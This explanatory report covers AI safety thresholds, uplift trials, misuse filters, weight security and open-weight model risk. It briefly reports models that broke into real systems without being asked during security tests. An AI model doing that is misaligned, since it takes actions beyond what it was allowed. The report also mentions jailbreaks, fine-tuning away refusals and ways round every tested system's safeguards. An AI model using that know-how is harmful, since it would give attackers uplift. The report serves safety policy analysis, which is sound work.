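Unlike the biological models, their approach draws attention to the tacit knowledge people gain by using weapons in a war. A chatbot cannot easily supply this knowledge, and fighters can take it elsewhere. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Reports that cartel members joined Ukraine's foreign legion for drone training came later, so they cannot explain the increase, but they suggest where such groups look for skills.

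The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, a far lower bar than in any of the surveys. A pre-mortem imagines that a failure has already happened and works backwards to its causes. Stephen Casper, one of the authors, explained the approach in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He predicts that the attacker will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

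Predictions about how an attack would happen are easier to learn from than a probability of 0.3%, because a single event can prove them wrong. They also help developers decide which weaknesses to fix. But they don't cover whether an attack will happen, so years without one would leave them untested. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, terrorists' known uses of AI had not reached the scale of mass-casualty attacks by December 2026.

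Casper's prediction about models also needs a firm definition of poor safeguards. After an attack with a closed model, almost everyone will say that its safeguards were poor. Unless someone has rated the models' safeguards beforehand, that half of the prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong.

### Whether the numbers are false precision

Kempkey and colleagues gave no figures for the separate risk that people might lose control of AI systems, because they thought this would create "false precision". Parts of the biological forecasts have the same problem. The 1.05% estimate is stated to a hundredth of a percentage point, but the top of its 90% range is 85 times the bottom. Rounding one input from 16% to 20% changes the result by a quarter. The evidence supports no more than an estimate of about 1%, possibly ten times higher or lower.

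Defenders of such forecasts reply that policy depends on numbers whether or not anyone states them. Righetti values the extra deaths in his AI scenario at about $100 billion a year, with a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion. A hypothetical safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of that harm would prevent $10 billion of harm a year on the central estimate and break even at the bottom of the range. A government that accepts the scenario but rejects the safeguard as too expensive is implying that the true harm is below $10 billion a year, which may be right but which the government should have to justify.

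In this example, the width of the range hardly affects the decision. Whether models have reached the capabilities in the scenario matters far more, and the 2025 trial suggests that they had not. If there were only a one in ten chance that current models had reached them, the central estimate would only just cover the safeguard's cost. If the safeguard cost $20 billion a year, a forecast of this quality could not settle whether to adopt it.

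A weakness of the reply is that working out the number behind a decision gives no evidence that the number is right. Some security decisions also don't need a number, such as the rule that describes the attacker American nuclear plants must defend against. But leaving out the number does not make a judgement more careful, as the official description of the smallpox risk as "low but not zero" showed.

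The stronger objection is that people often leave out a forecast's caveats when they quote it. Most documents that quoted the Lugar survey's figures left out how widely the answers varied. A headline figure of "1% a year" will probably also be quoted without its range or the words "if AI models reach these thresholds". Righetti reduces this danger by publishing an online version of the model in which readers can change the inputs.

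Carpenter and colleagues propose that people experienced in pricing risks read a detailed written scenario, estimate its probability and the loss it would cause, and revise the estimates as real events occur. They contrast this with prediction markets, which mostly use vague questions. A detailed scenario would have helped the Delphi experts, who may have had quite different catastrophes in mind, though nobody could learn from it how many people want to start an epidemic.

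Better evidence on how many people try to make a contagious weapon may already exist. Righetti points out that the police do not always publicise the plots they stop, and that government agencies may have private information about attempts. Even a rough official count of people who had spent a month or more trying would narrow the input with the widest range in the model, which chatbot trials cannot do.

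## Company thresholds for restricting powerful models

Several large AI companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass killing. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In November Google concluded that its new model had not reached the company's threshold. When Opus 4 was released, the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the companies' plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules on such models.

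### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using such a weapon. Someone with an undergraduate science degree has such a background. Nobody can measure significant assistance directly, so the company chose a set of tests and gave most of them numerical limits.

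Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the most direct test, an uplift trial in which volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Scores averaged 25% in the control group, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 (a weaker model released at the same time), and 63% with Opus 4. The average score was 2.53 times the control group's with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4. All the participants made critical errors.

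Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below the lower limit, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger, which was reasonable with groups this small. If the published margins of 13 points are standard deviations, the 95% range for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6. The upper limit made less sense because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4.

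Results on the other tests were mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where a score above 80% would have counted as evidence of the danger and one below 50% would have helped to rule it out. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. It also beat the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test, but so had an earlier model that Anthropic had released with ordinary safeguards.

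Anthropic therefore had to use judgement, and its decision on Sonnet 4 was more lenient. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the middle zone where the company's scheme called for further evaluation. Anthropic released it under the lower standard anyway, partly because Deloitte's specialists found it little better than its predecessor.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company must strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet shown that the model is far enough below it. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to release a model with weaker safeguards. If the rule had instead required stronger safeguards only for models shown to have reached the threshold, Opus 4 would have kept the old ones, because nobody had shown that it had.

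The burden of proof also affects how a small trial should be interpreted. RAND's exercise with 12 teams found no significant benefit from chatbots, which reassured some readers. Under Anthropic's rule, a trial too small to exclude a dangerous effect would be a reason to keep the safeguards on. The company then has a motive to pay for bigger trials, since good evidence could let it drop expensive safeguards. If safeguards were required only after a trial showed danger, a company would benefit from running weak tests.

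The drawback is that the doubt may never end. Written tests that models have already beaten can't rule out a risk, and Active Site's laboratory trial took more than a year, by which time companies had released newer models. Anthropic called its decision on Opus 4 provisional and left open the possibility of lifting the safeguards. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of company frameworks, reports that Anthropic still applied the same classification to its new models in April 2026. The classification may well be right for the newer models, since they are more capable.

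### What OpenAI and Google decided

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* acknowledges that there was no "definitive evidence" that the model could give such help. The company also treated GPT-5 as High that year. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) lists OpenAI's safeguards, including blocking risky content, sending suspicious requests to experts and monitoring for misuse. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

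Google DeepMind's threshold requires a model to help people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues report that the company found in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it. Google has to judge how much harm would follow, while OpenAI has to judge only what the model could help someone do, so this finding doesn't show that Gemini was less capable than its rivals. A model could give novices real help and still fall short of Google's threshold if the company thought few people would use it to attack.

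The companies also measure help from different starting points. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic with those available in 2023. With a fixed starting point, a company can't release a series of slightly better models and find each time that the latest one added almost nothing. But the comparison doesn't measure the marginal risk of one release. If a rival's chatbot already gives the same help, safeguards on the new model will prevent less harm than the comparison with 2021 or 2023 suggests.

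### Filters and the researchers they block

Under ASL-3, separate language models act as filters, scanning users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and blocking a narrow range of information. At first the filters covered only biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing prompts that reliably get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic concentrated on these because the experts it consulted thought an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly over a long project. The company doesn't try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

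Filters also block harmless requests, and attackers are so rare that most of the people affected will be innocent. If a million conversations about biology include ten with attackers, a filter that stops 95% of the attackers and 0.5% of everyone else would block nine or ten dangerous conversations and about 5,000 innocent ones. That may be justified if it prevents an epidemic, but the burden falls mostly on scientists who study dangerous pathogens to treat them, because their questions look most like an attacker's. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) illustrates what is at stake by describing models that already help scientists pick promising drugs and may soon help them design better vaccines.

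Anthropic can exempt organisations from some of the filters if they have an existing relationship with the company, basic security and a record of following its rules. Vetting organisations this way is much safer than trusting users' stated reasons, since Tech Against Terrorism found that chatbots complied far more often when testers claimed to be doing research. A large drug company can probably meet the conditions more easily than a new laboratory or an independent scientist. Vetting also does little to stop a trusted insider. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case, worked at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, which would surely have passed the vetting.

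### Which thieves the security should stop

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without these filters. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels. Each level specifies the kind of attacker a company should be able to stop, much as a design basis threat does for a nuclear plant.

| RAND level | Attacker the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
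| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations |

ASL-3 security is closest to the third level. Anthropic designed it to withstand criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers and broad, untargeted campaigns by states. Anthropic excluded states that target it specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights, and who are therefore best placed to steal them.

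Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that Opus 4 would add little to their ability to do harm. This reasoning is consistent with a threshold about novices. But a government that stole the weights might pass them on or lose them to other thieves, and novices could then get the unfiltered model.

The company listed more than 100 new security controls. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights needs a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the file is so large, the limit makes copying it slow enough to give security staff time to notice. Copying a hypothetical one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours at a billion bits a second, but about three months at a million. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release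 of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company was building new computing systems to protect its weights better.

### Cyberattacks, where there are incidents to count

Cybercrime is so common that analysts can start from actual losses. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. In 2024, victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI, in about 860,000 complaints. Even the worldwide estimate is far better grounded than any available for biological attacks.

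There is also good evidence that attackers use AI models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes for more than $500,000. That November it reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, although the model sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. Outsiders must rely largely on the company's account, because it holds the records. Neither case was catastrophic, and nobody knows how much the attackers could have done without AI.

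Companies' models have also broken into real systems without any attacker asking them to. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026, several during security tests, involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The incidents show that models can get into working systems as well as simulated ones, though none was a case of misuse.

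The UK's AI Security Institute tests this ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model had completed it before 2026, but two models released that April did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks, added safeguards and set up a trusted-access programme. Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply, because an earlier version of its policy had put off defining one and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

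Anthropic restricted access more strictly than the other company, although Anterola and colleagues present the other company as having a working rule and Anthropic as having none. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. A company can evidently hold a model back without a written threshold, but outsiders then can't predict its next decision or object when it breaks its own rule.

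### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The stated reason was that the filters that detect misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches, and it is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model.

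In 2025 the question was whether a model was dangerous enough to need better filters. By late 2026 Anthropic assumed that models were this dangerous and asked whether the filters were good enough. The newer question is easier to test in one respect, because a company can pay people to attack its filters and count how often they succeed. But the company still has to decide how many successes are too many, which depends on how much harm each could lead to.

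Amodei called such delays costly, but investors seem not to have minded. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is a poor measure of lost sales, but the rise weakens the argument that a listed company could never afford to slow down.

### A common threshold based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every company. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from

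expected harm a year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this for each kind of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences. For ransomware attacks on large firms, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful. At $4 million in harm per successful attack, the total is $100 billion. They then assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these would succeed. The 60% is the model's later score in the simulated attack. The extra harm is 5,000 × 60% × $4 million, or $12 billion.

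They estimate that unrestricted public access would cause $67.9 billion of harm a year across all ten kinds of attack. They use $1 billion, a figure borrowed from California law, as the benchmark for acceptable harm. That is 1.5% of the total, so safeguards would have to remove 98.5% of the harm. The table shows their estimates for different kinds of release.

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year |
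|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

On these figures, vetting customers is enough, but ordinary filters fall far short. However, Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between the rows come from guesses about how well each restriction works. The figures also don't account for the ways AI helps defenders. And they are yearly totals of many small crimes, while the legal figure they are compared with refers to a single incident, so a result above $1 billion doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely.

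A bigger problem with deriving a threshold this way is that it would restrict much weaker models. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm a year, mostly through phishing and fraud, which is about 50 times the benchmark. The method therefore cannot explain why Anterola and colleagues put the threshold at the first complete success in the simulation. They defend that choice separately, arguing that going from no successes to some is a real change in what models can do.

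They also try to guard against a lucky result by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the interval they chose, this happens whenever a model succeeds once, so the requirement gives no extra protection. The number of attempts matters much more, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 40% chance of reaching the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Companies would have to agree on that number and on how much computing power the model may use in each attempt.

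These faults can be fixed, and a shared test would still be an improvement. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have reached the threshold, and an outside auditor could have checked this. Anterola and colleagues don't propose a threshold for biology, because there are no attacks from which to estimate any of the three quantities, and no accepted test covers a whole attack.

### Companies that grade themselves

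At Anthropic, one internal team tests a model and another criticises the first team's report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide which safeguards the model needs. Outside specialists help with the tests, and the board receives the results. But the chief executive, who makes the final decision, also answers for the company's revenue, and the company writes its own thresholds.

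A company can also rewrite its thresholds. Anterola and colleagues report that the April 2026 version of the policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a biological threshold. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that its higher threshold, for help with weapons worse than any past catastrophe, would already cover many models if read literally, and said it would probably revise the wording. The literal reading may well be a poor guide to danger, as the company argued, but outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change corrects a real flaw or just suits the company. The same problem arose when American nuclear regulators removed weapons from their threat description after hearing from the industry.

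The companies have behaved better than the arrangement would suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted safeguards that their evidence did not strictly require, and Anthropic has since held back models it could have sold. Amodei has also asked for outside control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again calls for the law to require testing and auditing. In the meantime, Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access similar to an employee's. They can see more than an outside tester could, but the company still decides whether to restrict a model.

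Even if an independent examiner applied Anthropic's thresholds perfectly, some objections would remain. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and objects to the strategy of staying near the front to raise standards elsewhere, because it also draws other companies into the race.

### Whether the lone virus-maker gets too much attention

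Some security specialists think the companies test for too narrow a range of threats. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biosecurity at a British think tank. Hersman and Nelson argue that the field is too focused on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states, organised groups, explosives, chemical weapons and diseases that don't spread between people. Making sarin takes different steps from making a virus, so testing a model on virology reveals little about whether it could help someone make sarin.

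Anthropic's practice in 2025 partly supports them. Its threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but the company relied on British and American government institutes for chemical tests rather than running its own. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency assessed nuclear and radiological risks. A higher threshold did address states, by covering help to state programmes with moderate resources.

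The argument for concentrating on viruses is that an epidemic could kill far more people than other attacks. In Righetti's model, an epidemic kills about 2.5 million people, nearly 200,000 times as many as the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, so even a very unlikely epidemic can account for more expected deaths than many likelier attacks. But the estimate of how many people would try to start an epidemic is mostly guesswork, whereas terrorists have already used sarin and explosives. A chemical test also costs little compared with developing a frontier model, so a company can add one and keep its virology tests.

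Mauroni goes further and doubts that AI makes much difference. He accepts that a model could help someone handle and grow an organism, but argues that it would not solve the problems of obtaining a dangerous strain and spreading it, and that an angry loner with a high-school education would find it easier to buy a rifle. He is probably right about most such people, but the companies' thresholds concern people with some scientific training, and a contagious virus is much easier to spread than anthrax. His objection is stronger on the difficulty of obtaining the virus, and measures other than chatbot filters can also make that harder.

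## Open-weight models and the question of added risk

A company can filter, vet and ban users only while it runs the model on its own computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download the models, change them and run them in private. In July 2024 the US commerce department concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting these releases, and advised the government to watch for danger instead. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Two committee chairs in the House of Representatives wanted limits on the use of Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones.

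### What publishing the weights changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, and users can adapt them freely and run them on their own machines. The developer can't see how people use them or take them back. One benefit of these differences is that a hospital can use a model without sending patients' records to another company. Another is that researchers can repeat an experiment because the developer can't withdraw the model.

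The developer's safeguards matter very little to a threat estimate for an open-weight model, because a user can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data) so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Only one person needs the skill to do this, because that person can post the altered model for everyone else. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already online.

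Mistakes are also permanent. Righetti's schedule of regular trials assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards later. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this once the weights are public, so its risk assessment has to be right on the day of release and has to account for future fine-tuning methods as well as current ones.

### A framework for marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues, some of whom worked at organisations that publish or host open models, thought people were arguing about the danger of these models without agreeing on what to compare it with. They proposed a six-step analysis for each kind of misuse. The table shows their example, using AI to find flaws in software automatically.

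| Step | Answer for finding software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers have used other automated tools for this for years |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders layer their protections, run the same tools first and pay outsiders to report flaws |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of an attacker doing this successfully with an open model |
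| 5. Judge how easily defenders can adapt | Models help defenders too, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models don't greatly change the balance between attack and defence |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But when Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk, because open models had made such images much easier to produce and had already harmed people.

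They also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies had not shown an increase in danger, though the dangers may still have been large. The framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, so it can't settle whether to publish a model. It also doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

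Its last step has turned out to be the most useful, because it lists what would have to change for the conclusion to fail. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts. Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had kept from the public, did so in 14%. Some defenders had been able to use Mythos Preview since April, four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, so the assumption about better access held for them but not for everyone else. The test measured ability, not attacks that had taken place, but the fourth and sixth rows of the table clearly need new answers.

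### The decision to watch

President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the question in 2023. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in 2024. NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the open-weight models then available. Under its plan, officials would collect and evaluate evidence, then act on the results, if necessary by restricting access to later models.

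The NTIA said that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could perfectly predict future models' performance, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). The agency did not claim to have shown that open models were safe, and it acknowledged that its report gave little insight into future releases.

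This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, when RAND's and OpenAI's trials had found no statistically significant benefit to would-be attackers. The weak point was the step from monitoring to acting. In a master's thesis from Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) observes that governments have named restriction as one of the strongest safeguards available but have no clear mechanism for deciding to use it. Open models also cannot be recalled, so if officials wait until one proves dangerous, they are too late for that model. They would have to act on what closed models can do, treating it as a forecast of what open models will be able to do.

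### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

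The altered version of gpt-oss refused almost nothing, but it still did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had rated below its High threshold. On external biology tests, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

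Fine-tuning gpt-oss to estimate the worst case is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses bad requests, which had been the usual practice. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they biased the comparison by not fine-tuning the rival models. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. A more serious limit is that they estimated the worst case with 2025 methods, and better methods may raise it.

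The comparison with o3 is also only partly reassuring. o3 was among the models that did not help Active Site's novices complete their laboratory tasks, so a model that matched it probably could not have enabled most novices to make a virus either. But that trial was too small to rule out a real benefit.

### Which attacker a developer has in mind

OpenAI described its imagined attacker in some detail, which is unusual. Zhang read the safety policies of 12 developers and found that some describe a specific person, while others use only labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". The start-up Magic's policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million. Four of the 12 policies don't describe an attacker at all. Major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published nothing of this kind, although they have the least control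 over their models after release.

Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they test a model, using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The description would then determine the test. For example, a developer has to decide whether a model counts as able to do a task if it succeeds once in five tries, or once in a hundred. The answer should depend on how many tries the attacker can make.

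The proposed attacker profile would make tests easier to compare, and it resembles the design basis threat for nuclear plants. But a single profile fits open-weight models imperfectly, because a skilled programmer with no wish to hurt anyone may remove the safeguards, and someone with no technical skill may then misuse the modified model. A developer who profiles only the second person will assume that the safeguards still work against a novice, even though the programmer has already removed them.

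### How far behind open models are

The case for monitoring depends partly on how long open models take to match closed ones, since that lag determines how much warning there is. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models had reached the hacking ability that closed ones had shown four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, for which the institute had less evidence.

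The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap in general ability, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that CAISI found the gap widening. These findings are compatible, since a model can be close to the frontier at hacking and further behind in other areas. None of them measures how far open-weight models lag in helping a novice with laboratory work.

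A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in what models can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the UK institute built with strong protections. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best result in the network simulations reported in July, failed every time. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run, though the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and no human defenders were watching the network. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one could do the same by the spring or summer of 2027, which gives defenders until then to prepare.

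### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on China published a seven-month investigation led by their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. They found that American companies were widely using Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text, and that in August 60% of American requests through one popular service went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

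The chairs argued that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in hacking. The British estimate supports this, as does a NIST estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. The chairs added that an attacker could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also cited an attack on several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack is evidence that criminals use open models, but it does not show that the attacker would have failed with other tools.

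*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The government had already banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems in October. These measures concern Americans who use Chinese models for ordinary business, and Uren finds the chairs vague about the security risk of that use. Their evidence about attackers is more specific, but a ban on federal use won't stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3. The chairs also want the United States to build competitive open-weight models of its own. That would reduce dependence on China, but models equally good at hacking would be just as useful to attackers.

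### A baseline that rises with each release

Critics of the marginal-risk test object that it lets total risk grow without limit. Suppose that each new open model makes attackers 10% more likely to succeed than the best open model already available does, and that regulators consider a 10% increase too small to worry about. After ten releases, attackers are 2.6 times as likely to succeed, even though every release passed the test. Two developers can also take turns releasing models, each citing the other's latest model as proof that its own adds little risk.

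OpenAI's test of gpt-oss only partly avoids the problem of risk adding up across releases. Its High threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, a fixed baseline. But Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier releases to the comparison with existing models, because OpenAI could not intervene after release. The permanence of a release is at least as good a reason to worry about that accumulated risk.

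Defenders of the marginal test reply that withholding a model no better than one already online prevents nothing. This is true of a single release, so the test suits a company deciding about one model. But a government writing a rule for every future release should count all the harm the rule would prevent, which is the cumulative increase across those releases.

How much harm a rule would prevent depends on what developers do in countries that don't adopt it. Anterola and colleagues' figures, which rest partly on guesses, imply that publishing the weights of a model like Mythos Preview would do $96.5 billion more harm a year than offering it to the public with filters. Banning an American company from publishing such a model would prevent about $24 billion of harm if a Chinese rival published one three months after the planned American release, but almost none if the Chinese model came first.

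Restrictions also harm people who aren't attackers. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reports that in June 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Security teams outside the United States therefore lost a tool that their attackers could partly replace for free. Export limits on encryption similarly hindered honest customers more than careful terrorists. Garbarino and Moolenaar share this worry, and in July the House Committee on Homeland Security announced that they were examining whether American defenders had to choose between restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones.

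### Evidence that could change minds

People who favour restrictions should worry less if repeated trials against a fixed baseline show no rise in total risk. For example, researchers could rerun Active Site's trial with the best open model, stripped of its safeguards, and compare the results with those of novices who had only the 2025 internet. Evidence that closed models offer little protection would also weaken the case for restrictions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that by December 2025 the UK institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though these were becoming harder to find. If attackers can easily use closed models too, keeping weights private prevents less harm than the forecasters may have assumed when they included it among their safeguards.

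Opponents of restrictions should reconsider if investigators traced serious attacks to abilities that only an American open model had supplied, or if foreign developers fell further behind. The second possibility depends partly on American companies, because the chairs found that much of China's apparent progress came from copying the outputs of American models, often through fraudulent accounts. If American companies stopped the copying and the gap then widened, a restriction on American weights would delay attackers for longer. The chairs also mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the argument that attackers can always turn to a Chinese model would weaken with each new generation, although copies already downloaded would remain in use.

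## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Biologists can order custom DNA online. Most large suppliers check these orders for the genes of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, but no American law requires all of them to. In November 2026 the White House made federal research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen. A Senate bill would require every company that sells to Americans to screen. In June the heads of the largest AI companies, scientists and DNA suppliers asked Congress for such a law. People with very different views of AI support mandatory screening, largely because its value doesn't depend much on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

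### What a supplier checks

To order synthetic DNA, a customer sends a supplier a text file of the sequence, and the supplier makes the molecule and mails it in a vial. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls DNA suppliers "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists". Viruses cause the most concern because skilled scientists can sometimes recover a virus from a copy of its genome, without a sample of the virus itself.

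Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms. If the closest match is a listed pathogen or toxin, an expert usually reviews the order. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so false alarms are common and expensive to review.

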